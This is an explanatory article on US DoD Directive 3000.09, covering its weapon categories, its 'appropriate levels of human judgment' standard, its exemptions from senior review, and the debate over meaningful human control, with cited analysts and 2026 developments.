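# DoD Directive 3000.09 and Its "Appropriate Levels of Human Judgment" Standard

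## What is Directive 3000.09, and what does it cover?

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can find, choose or attack targets with some independence from the people who launch them. The Department issued it on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with a revised text on 25 January 2023. Both versions require designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both also require senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding (release for operational use). Neither version bans autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that a number of news reports have claimed otherwise.

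The United States was the first country to announce a policy on fully autonomous weapons when it issued the 2012 directive, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The 2023 version keeps most of the original text, and Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on these weapons, judged that it did not radically change the policy. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Department to update the directive again within 90 days.

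### An order inside the Department

The Department sets its own rules in documents called issuances, and a directive carries the most senior signature. The current rulebook for issuances, *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), uses the Department of War name, which has been the Department's second name since September 2025. Apart from charters for particular offices, it reserves directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. Only those two officials may sign a directive. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the 2012 text of Directive 3000.09, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text.

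A directive binds the Department's own components: the Office of the Secretary, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, the defense agencies and a few smaller bodies. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the reissued text, Paul Scharre (2023) describes the core of Directive 3000.09 as guidance to these components on the steps they must take regarding autonomy in weapons. Congress did not pass it, so it is not a statute, and it is not a regulation for the public either. Under the rulebook, the Department must publish any rule that directs the public or another agency in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government's collected regulations.

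The Department of Defense can amend or cancel its own directives. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Department reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current. In May 2017 the Department made an administrative change to titles and references, and the amended text no longer contains the expiry clause. Departmental practice still called for updating or cancelling the directive at ten years, as the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, noted when the anniversary was near. Hicks reissued the directive two months after the original expiry date.

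The 2026 rulebook also limits a directive of this kind to twelve pages and bars it from including procedures. The 2023 text is more than twenty pages long and includes a review procedure with a flow chart. Unless the Department waived the limit, a successor would have to cut material or move some of it into an instruction, a lower-ranking issuance that an under secretary can sign.

### How the 2012 text came about

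In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted that November. The Department then had no public policy on how much autonomy a weapon should have. Scharre led the working group that drafted one. Carter signed it two days after Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic released a report, too soon for the report to have prompted the policy.

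In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Ash Carter (2022) later described what he had in mind. He imagined facing news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed innocent bystanders and telling reporters that the Department was not at fault because "the machine did it". He thought people would rightly regard that answer as immoral.

Carter also explained why the directive does not require a "man in the loop". He considered the phrase technically ignorant because autonomous systems are meant to work faster and more accurately than people, often without any link to them. His example was a guided anti-air missile. For at least the last part of their flight, most such missiles steer by a seeker in the nose, using software that engineers designed and tested years earlier. Nobody can insert a person into that circuit, so the drafters chose wording that allowed other, more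 practical forms of human judgment.

The directive Carter signed deals mostly with prevention, although his worry was about responsibility after a tragedy. Its stated aim is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The 2012 text uses "failure" broadly, to cover coding errors, malfunctions, human error, lost communications, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. A weapon that works exactly as its engineers specified can therefore still fail in the directive's sense if an enemy fools it or an operator misreads its display.

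Carter recalled that, as Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, he told people who asked that the Department would not use "truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force. The directive contains no such promise and includes a process by which officials may approve such systems.

### The definitions

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the sophistication of the technology matters much less. These definitions reached a wider public in February 2026, when the Department and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis prompted by the order to update the directive, tests the definitions against real weapons and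 finds several points where they are unclear.

Six terms in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) carry most of the weight.

| Term | Meaning in the 2023 text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Harpy, an Israeli drone that detects and destroys enemy radars, which Just Security considers arguably autonomous |
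| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, which Scharre gives as an example |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | A weapon intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A "fire and forget" missile that homes in on the aircraft its pilot chose |
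| Target selection | The step of singling out one target, or one specific group of targets, for attack | An operator marks one parked bomber on a screen as the thing to hit |
| Specific target group | A discrete group of potential targets; a general class or a type of target does not count | One particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model |
| Unintended engagement | The use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage | An air defense battery fires on a friendly aircraft after misclassifying it |

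The directive has two categories of weapon, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and operator-supervised weapons are a subcategory of the second. An operator-supervised weapon can attack without any input after activation, and the person watching can only call the attack off. Analysts often say that a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for other autonomous weapons, but this shorthand suggests three separate categories.

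The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons matters because purely semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval. Their software may still search for and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, as long as the operator decides what to engage. Just Security gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone strike on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone's software could adjust its path after it lost its radio link, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate the drone on impact.

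Under the 2023 text, the semi-autonomous category also includes some homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on and picks up whatever lies in its field of view. They qualify if their users rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the probability that only the selected targets are in view at that moment. The classification therefore depends partly on how a crew fires the missile. The definition easily covers a shot at a lone ship whose position the crew knows, but it fits much less well when the crew fires the same missile into a crowded strait using old information.

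A single drone may also meet the directive's definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon, because the first depends on what the weapon *can* do and the second on what people intend it to do. The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American defense company Anduril, can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another in swarms. According to Just Security, the drone can execute the entire mission cycle by itself, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each engagement. The drone would then be capable of acting autonomously but used, by choice, as a semi-autonomous weapon.

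The Turkish Kargu-2 shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a choice. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes. Inspecting the drone would not settle the matter, because the answer depends on how its users set it up and what they selected before launch.

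The 2023 text defines "specific target group", a phrase the 2012 text used without explanation. Scharre says the phrase had caused considerable confusion and regards the definition as the most significant clarification in the revision. The definition matters because if "all tanks of this model" could count as a group, an operator could "select" it by naming the model, and a weapon free to roam in search of such tanks would qualify as semi-autonomous.

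The definition still leaves hard cases. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The text does not directly address whether the drones may then search the area for them one by one. The answer seems to depend largely on whether the drones can still distinguish the original tanks from others of the same model. If they cannot, they are searching for a type of target, which the definition rules out, and the commander's approval no longer covers what they hit.

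### What falls inside and outside the directive

The 2023 version covers the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These include crewed and remotely operated armed platforms, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. An ordinary homing missile therefore falls under the directive's design and testing rules, even though it needs no special approval. The directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic, like a warhead, or non-kinetic, like some forms of electronic attack.

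The exclusions are these:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that carries no weapons
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded explosive ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The Department does not give reasons for the directive's exemptions. Some are easy to understand, since an unguided shell does not select targets and the operator of a wire-guided missile steers it to the target. The exemption for mines is harder to explain, because an armed mine explodes against whatever triggers it, with no further human action, which comes close to the directive's own description of an autonomous weapon.

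The directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons has become more important as militaries use AI earlier in the decisions that lead to a strike. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would process incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where these would fall under the directive, and cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already advises on or automates steps before and after anyone aims a weapon. Suppose a program recommends a target, an officer accepts the recommendation, and a crew fires a guided missile at it. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. On a plain reading, the directive's tests apply to the missile but not to the program, however much the officer relied on it.

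The 2023 directive requires foreign sales and transfers of the weapons it covers to go through the Defense Department's existing technology security and disclosure procedures, and adds no separate test for autonomy. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, objects that this does nothing to curb the spread of such weapons.

The clinic also points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad, or to police forces and border agencies. When the clinic wrote in 2023, the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The directive has this limit because it comes from the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who can give orders to the Navy but not to the CIA.

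For the weapons and organizations it does cover, the 2023 text has four working parts:

- A design standard: weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily.
- Testing duties: the military services and other developers must check hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt.
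- A senior review: three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding.
- Duties on commanders: they must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing, operator training and approval, and with the law of war. Without specific approval, they may not modify or employ it in a way that takes it outside the uses exempt from senior review.

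## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

The human judgment standard is one sentence in the Department of Defense's 2023 text. The commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and the weapons "will be designed to allow" this. The Department kept this language from the 2012 version. Scharre thinks changing it would have been very significant, since the phrase has been a centerpiece of the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

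### Reading the sentence

The sentence places a duty on the people who design weapons. Elsewhere, the 2023 text assigns that duty to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. They must also develop tactics, doctrine and training for each weapon, so a missile with an excellent control panel but no training program would not meet the requirement.

"Allow" means only that the weapon must make it possible for people to exercise judgment. A console might display each possible target clearly, show why the software flagged it and give the operator a full minute to decide. Its design would meet the standard even if the operator exercised no judgment and approved every target without looking. The operator's fault would fall under a separate paragraph, which requires people to use these weapons with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive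 comes closest to ordering people to exercise judgment where it restates the Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which is that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they develop, deploy or use AI.

The directive refers to commanders as well as operators, so the judgment may come from someone who does not operate the weapon. It may also be exercised during planning, because officials who review a proposed weapon before development must check that its design allows enough judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". The Congressional Research Service reads the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

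Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 directive uses "will" where the 2012 version used "shall", and thought "will" suggests a prediction more than an obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the Department had only followed its style guide's rule against using "shall". If so, the two versions carry the same force.

"Appropriate" is the least clear word in the standard. The directive's glossary defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Brennan Deveraux (2026) counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the directive. He finds that the ambiguity leaves commanders without a statement of what they must do before they use an autonomous weapon.

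### Where the 2023 text is more specific

Other provisions deal with what people need in order to judge well:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example because it shows which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform.
- The interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
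- Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technologies and data sources.
- The military services must certify that operators have trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics.
- The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator.
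- People who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and against whom forces may fire.

The training duty draws on experience with Patriot air defense batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. American officials have cited studies finding that such failures often came from operator error and that better training could prevent them.

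The requirement to make the technology explainable may be harder to meet. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, argues that commanders may need explanations more than accuracy, because explanations let them assess risk and adjust controls as conditions change. Deveraux agrees that explanations are useful but calls the requirement ambitious, given how machine learning systems work. He thinks the Department may have to make exceptions and rely more on audits after the event.

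Deveraux also reads the limit on time and area strictly. He says a weapon that cannot reach an operator for new guidance must destroy itself or return to base. The directive requires the weapon only to terminate the engagement and does not specify what happens to the weapon afterwards.

These provisions are fairly precise about how well operators must understand a weapon, but much less so about how much operators must decide for themselves. The duty to follow the law of war does not clarify the second point because, as Deveraux observes, the same general statement could apply to any weapon.

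### The explanation the United States gave in Geneva

The fullest official account of the phrase is a US working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. American diplomats submitted it in August 2018 to the group of government experts in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The paper explains the directive's 2012 text, but the sentence containing the phrase has the same content in the 2023 text.

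In the paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ across weapons, types of warfare, operational settings, and domains such as sea and land. It can also differ between functions of the same weapon, since a computer may do some of them better than a person.

The United States argued that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. It cited three defensive systems that can hit incoming missiles with much greater speed and accuracy than a gunner aiming by hand: the rapid-fire Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Aegis combat system, and Patriot. It expected more such cases as the technology improves.

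The paper also separates judgment from control. An operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" by reflexively pressing a button whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation can also support judgment by taking over basic tasks, which leaves the operator more time to understand the wider situation. The paper compares this to an Air Force system that takes control for a few seconds when a pilot is about to fly into the ground, does what the pilot wanted, and hands control back once the danger has passed.

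The example of the reflexive operator shows that a weapon could fail the standard even with a person approving every shot, if the design gave that person no time or information to think with. But the paper contains no test for how much time or information would be enough.

The United States made clear that people can exercise judgment before launch. Sensors and computers let them set "the parameters for when, where, and how force is deployed" without steering the weapon throughout. One parameter is a boundary. An autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex resembles artillery fired at the same area, provided the whole complex is a lawful target. Another is a signature, such as a radar frequency that civilian equipment does not generally emit. The American HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell already detect categories of target and guide themselves to the targets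 they find.

The paper describes the standard as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes targeting "decisions". In the American view, the programming carries out the intentions of the people using the weapon, so they have not handed the decision to a machine. They remain responsible for the result whether or not they had manual control.

### "Human in the loop" and "meaningful human control"

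The drafters of the 2023 directive left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose, according to Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop, though officials and journalists often say it does. By appropriate human judgment he means an informed human decision before the use of force, with a person accountable for it.

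Horowitz objects to the phrase "in the loop" because people use it for two different things. At the operational level, a commander always approves the mission and sends forces into the field, but at the tactical level there may be nobody watching when a weapon strikes, as is already the case with many ordinary missiles. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the President's decisions to start or stop using them.

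Deveraux goes further and argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design every weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He wants the Department to redefine the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. That would end the confusion, but every weapon would count as having a human in the loop, so the phrase would no longer separate good designs from bad ones.

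Many states and most campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of nongovernmental groups, told the Geneva meeting that states should require such control over target selection and engagement, "and for each individual attack". It wanted a ban on weapons that operate without such control. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that at least three-quarters of the states in the discussion focused on human control, although some used other terms.

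US allies have not agreed on one wording. The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, lists several. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording. British defense documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", and explain that the second means human involvement should suit the context.

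Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" to "judgment" because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon from doing harm. A person may correctly judge that an attack should stop but have no way to stop it. The United States replied in its 2018 paper that control is a means and "should not be" an end in itself. It argued that the law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, but does not require human control as such. On this view, a highly automated weapon may sometimes meet these requirements better.

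The 2023 revision removed several references to "control", including one to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch counts the deletion as a problem, but that phrase was about outsiders seizing a weapon, and the 2023 text still requires protection against them. The revision also kept the word in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which applies only if "operator control is retained" over the decision to select targets.

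"Meaningful human control" is no more exact than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Deveraux reports that delegates in Geneva have criticized both phrases as too vague and subjective. Russia objected in 2024 that "meaningful human control" had no general relation to law and only politicized the talks.

### One munition, three uses

A loitering munition shows what the wording means in practice. It is a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles an area and then dives onto a target. The same model could fly three quite different missions.

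| Mission | What people decide | What the software does | Category in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed targets | An operator approves each vehicle before the munition attacks it | Searches, tracks, alerts the operator and guides the dive | Semi-autonomous |
| Named formation | An operator selects one particular column of vehicles before launch | Picks out vehicles within that column and times the attack | Semi-autonomous |
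| Area search | A commander sets a vehicle type, a boundary and a limit of two hours | Finds and attacks vehicles that nobody had identified at launch | Autonomous |

The 2023 text prohibits none of these missions. The area search would normally need senior approval, and so would a munition with that mode, even if crews mostly used it against confirmed targets.

When an operator must confirm each target, people exercise judgment twice, first when they launch the munition and again when they decide whether it should strike a particular vehicle. The second decision involves little judgment if the operator has only three seconds and a blurred picture. An interface that forced operators to decide under those conditions could be challenged under the standard, even though a human was in the loop.

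For the named formation, the main judgment comes when the operator selects the column. The danger is that the facts change between that selection and the strike. In its 2018 paper, the United States gave the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander had authorized an attack. Hitting the authorized target would then count as an unintended engagement. The limit on time and area reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a ceasefire can begin ten minutes after launch.

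In the area search, people make all the targeting judgments in advance. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a later paper for the Geneva talks, accepts that it can be lawful to use a weapon that selects targets "the commander or operator did not know of" when it was activated. This can be done by confining the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as a tank depot, or by using a weapon that recognizes its intended targets reliably enough.

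The commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. According to the 2020 paper, that estimate should draw on:

- how many civilians are likely to be in the area during the hours of operation
- how well the weapon selects military targets
- what danger its attacks pose to people nearby
- how many real targets the area is likely to contain
- how far precautions such as warnings, monitoring or self-destruct devices would help

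A commander could make this estimate with some confidence for a two-hour search of an empty desert, but with less confidence for the same search along a busy road. The estimate would also depend heavily on the type of vehicle, because software can distinguish a tracked missile launcher from civilian traffic more easily than a fighter's pickup truck from a farmer's. Deveraux suggests that the Department could forbid the use of autonomous weapons against people, or against wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, which the directive does not do.

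The directive would rule out an area search with no boundary or time limit. Scharre concludes from the 2023 wording that the Department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the limit depends on what the commander and operator intend, and the directive sets no maximum, so a two-week search of a whole province would also be bounded. An objection to that mission would have to come from the law of war, the rules of engagement or the officials reviewing the weapon.

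The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' rule would instead prohibit the area search, in which no person selects the targets, and would permit attacks on confirmed targets if the confirmation was more than a formality. It might permit the attack on the named formation, depending on whether strikes on several vehicles in one column count as a single attack.

### The dispute over a minimum

The area search shows why Human Rights Watch considers the standard inadequate. Neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it, so outsiders have no minimum they could use to show that a particular weapon falls short. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection can gradually weaken when armed forces accept limited human judgment and substitute a machine's probabilities for decisions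 people are legally expected to make.

Horowitz replies that the campaigners' alternative, "meaningful human control," implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons already in use do not meet. Unguided weapons meet it even less, since nobody can redirect an artillery shell after it is fired. Carter made a similar point about homing missiles when he explained why the 2012 text did not require a man in the loop.

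Horowitz tests his reading on increasingly difficult cases, including Phalanx, a weapon the Navy has deployed since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when more missiles arrive than anyone can track, the operator can switch it to automatic. When the operator does so, the command has already authorized the weapon's use to protect the ship, and the operator has judged that the situation requires automatic mode.

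His next case is a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its target after launch. Jamming has cut communications in the area, so nobody can overrule the missile in flight. Horowitz thinks launching it involves the same human judgment as launching an existing radar-guided missile, but with a more capable seeker. A harder case is a drone aircraft that a commander authorizes to hunt enemy bombers, and that launches its own missiles when it identifies one. The commander exercises human judgment by approving the mission and is responsible for the outcome. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be harder still because it would meet such varied situations and targets, and he expects people would have to oversee it closely.

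These examples are a strong argument against requiring someone to supervise every weapon until impact, but a weaker one against setting any minimum requirement. The limit on time and area is already a fixed rule for every weapon the directive covers, and Horowitz does not claim that it is too restrictive. His own interpretation of the standard, an informed human decision before the use of force, could be a second fixed rule. It would be harder to settle how specific that decision has to be. Approving an attack on one bomber is a narrower judgment than approving attacks on any bomber in a war zone, and Horowitz accepts both.

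In 2018, the United States also argued against a fixed standard on the grounds that technology changes so quickly that a detailed rule could be obsolete soon after states agreed on it. This objection applies to rules about particular interfaces or control systems, but it is weaker against a rule about what a person must know or decide, which need not depend on the technology.

Some people close to the military also want clearer wording. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense whom Deveraux quotes, considers existing policies "not specific enough". He proposes that the use of an autonomous weapon should meet the standard if that use follows directly from "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". He rejects direct human control over every part of an engagement as impractical.

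Deveraux would turn the standard into a procedure. A staff trained and certified on autonomous weapons would plan the attack as it plans other lawful attacks, and a commander with the right authority would release the weapon. The staff would work through a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the time the weapon may operate without human contact. Completing this process would satisfy the standard. Inspectors could check compliance far more easily than today, but a staff can complete a checklist without thinking carefully about it.

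DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues instead that the Department should adopt meaningful human control. The Senate has made its own attempt to define "appropriate levels of human judgment."

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Department has meanwhile changed its guidance on the stages before a weapon is launched. In April 2026 it approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, the doctrine on how American forces identify and deal with targets, but did not publish the text. Bloomberg, which had seen internal documents, described the revision on 25 June. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that an update took place, since the Air Force revised its own targeting doctrine to match and adopted at least 50 changed definitions.

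Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action, according to *Le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a news report on Bloomberg's findings. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps under human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, gives the wording as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

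The reported wording does not establish Wondrasek's conclusion that people can no longer assume a human always pulls the trigger. An "action" in the targeting process might be flagging a vehicle in drone footage or assigning a sensor to follow it, so AI could start such steps while people still approve every strike. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still decide on each use of force.

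The human role was already changing before the doctrine. At a symposium in February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Department's chief AI officer, asked whether a human would be in the loop for every autonomous decision and said, "I don't think that's possible anymore" (The Washington Times, 2024). At the same event, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions.

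The directive does little to govern this shift because its standard does not cover most of the software that proposes targets. An officer who approves a proposed target after a glance acts much like the person in the 2018 paper who presses a button by reflex, yet the missile that a crew then fires can still comply with the directive. Wondrasek cites the scholar Craig Douglas Albert's argument that oversight means little when people under time pressure approve recommendations mechanically.

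The American paper of 2020 offers a better guide to such cases than the directive does. In it, the United States accepted that commanders may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military target, provided they take due care to protect civilians. Whether they have taken due care depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight they give its output against other intelligence, and how urgent the decision is. A ship's crew could reasonably trust the machine when a missile is seconds away, but an officer with an afternoon to check a building would have much less justification for doing so.

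## Which weapons need senior approval?

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires two senior approvals for every autonomous weapon that does not fit one of four exemptions. The first must come before formal development. In the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Engineers can therefore build and test early prototypes without this approval.

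### The flow chart

A one-page flow chart in the directive reduces the rules to these questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, because it does not differ substantially from what officials approved?
2. Is the weapon intended for use only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
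4. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
5. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

A weapon goes to senior review if the answer to every question is no. Otherwise, it goes through the Department's ordinary acquisition process. If the reviewing officials reject a weapon, the Department may not develop or field it unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver for urgent military need.

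A time-critical attack leaves defenders very little time to respond, and a saturation attack uses more weapons than they can counter one by one. The full text also sets limits that the chart omits. The exemption covers weapons that protect crewed platforms or staffed installations only if they serve "local defense", and it covers an uncrewed vehicle's defenses only if the vehicle is "operationally deployed".

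The table shows how the questions apply to six weapons. The Navy fielded the Phalanx gun decades before the directive, so the first row covers a hypothetical new gun of the same kind.

| Proposed weapon | Result under the 2023 text | A change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles | Exempt, as supervised defense of a crewed platform | Setting the gun to select people as targets |
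| A homing missile sent at a ship the operator chose | Exempt, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Adding a mode in which the missile hunts for any ship of that type |
| A loitering munition that seeks any radar of a given type | Senior review | Requiring an operator to select each radar, and removing the search mode |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel | Exempt, as supervised defense of an uncrewed vessel | Removing the operator's ability to stop an engagement |
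| An unarmed-looking drone that finds radars and jams them | Exempt, as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Fitting a warhead |
| An approved drone that engineers retrain on new targets | Depends on what the officials approved | Choosing targets much closer to, or further from, the approved ones |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Phalanx with munitions like the Israeli Harpy as long-fielded weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Under the directive, a new American version of Phalanx would be exempt from senior approval because it protects a crew from missiles that are seconds away, but a new American version of Harpy would need approval because no exemption covers a weapon that searches for radars in enemy territory.

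The exemption for jamming applies even if no operator supervises the weapon and the weapon is not defending anything. A drone could search for enemy radars and jam them at the start of an attack without senior review as long as it complied with the Department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons.

Exempt weapons skip only the senior officials' decision and still need legal review, testing and the usual acquisition approvals. The senior officials may never see an exempt weapon, because the military service or agency that wants it first judges whether it needs their review. A working group of officials will advise on that question if the service asks. Acquisition rules must require a written record of any exemption before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box that programs have to check. The directive does not require anyone to send the record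 to the senior officials, so a program office that misread an exemption could keep a weapon from reaching them.

The directive excludes mines, but the encapsulated torpedo mine is an odd case. It sits underwater until a ship passes, then releases a torpedo that chases the ship. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine because it in effect selects and engages its own target. The United States has retired its version, but Russia and China have one in service. If the U.S. Navy wanted a new one, it could argue that the weapon was a mine and needed no review under the directive.

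### Supervised defenses and their targets

Supervised defensive weapons were already common when the Department wrote the directive. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had or were developing them. Besides Aegis and Patriot, their examples include the Dutch Goalkeeper system and devices that shoot down rockets aimed at armored vehicles. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

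Scharre and Horowitz stressed that militaries had used these defenses narrowly. The weapons protected bases and vehicles with people in them and fired at objects. Operators watched them in real time and were close enough to disable them by hand if the software failed or an enemy hacked it.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles keeps only some of those conditions. An operator must still supervise the weapon, and its targets must still be equipment, but nobody has to be close enough to switch it off by hand. Scharre also notes that this exemption, unlike the one for crewed platforms, is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised gun on an uncrewed vessel could therefore qualify even if it fired on a single slow boat and the operator had several minutes to decide.

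Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told the defense news site Breaking Defense that the exemption makes it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, the four-legged robot. The exemption would cover a gun that protects the robot from other machines while an operator watches. A robot that hunted enemy soldiers would still need approval, because it would be attacking people and not defending a vehicle.

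Both exemptions depend on effective supervision, which is difficult when engagements are very fast. The definition requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Scharre and Horowitz observe that operators of such defenses may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, although they can stop the weapon from continuing. If the first wrong shot brings down a friendly aircraft, stopping the second does not prevent unacceptable damage. On a strict reading, some of the fastest defenses would not meet the definition, even though the exemption exists for attacks that leave people too little time to act.

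A sailor beside a gun can cut its power, but the supervisor of an uncrewed vessel depends on a communications link that an enemy may jam. The exemption does not specify what the gun must do if the link fails, so only the directive's general limit on time and area would apply.

The scope of these exemptions depends heavily on whether a vehicle with people inside counts as a "materiel" target. The directive's glossary refers readers to the Department's dictionary of military terms. Scharre explains that "materiel" is the military's term for equipment, as opposed to people, and lists aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples. He reads the exemption as covering weapons that target objects but not people. In their 2015 paper, he and Horowitz likewise include aircraft among the objects that existing defenses attack, and contrast anti-vehicle weapons with anti-personnel weapons.

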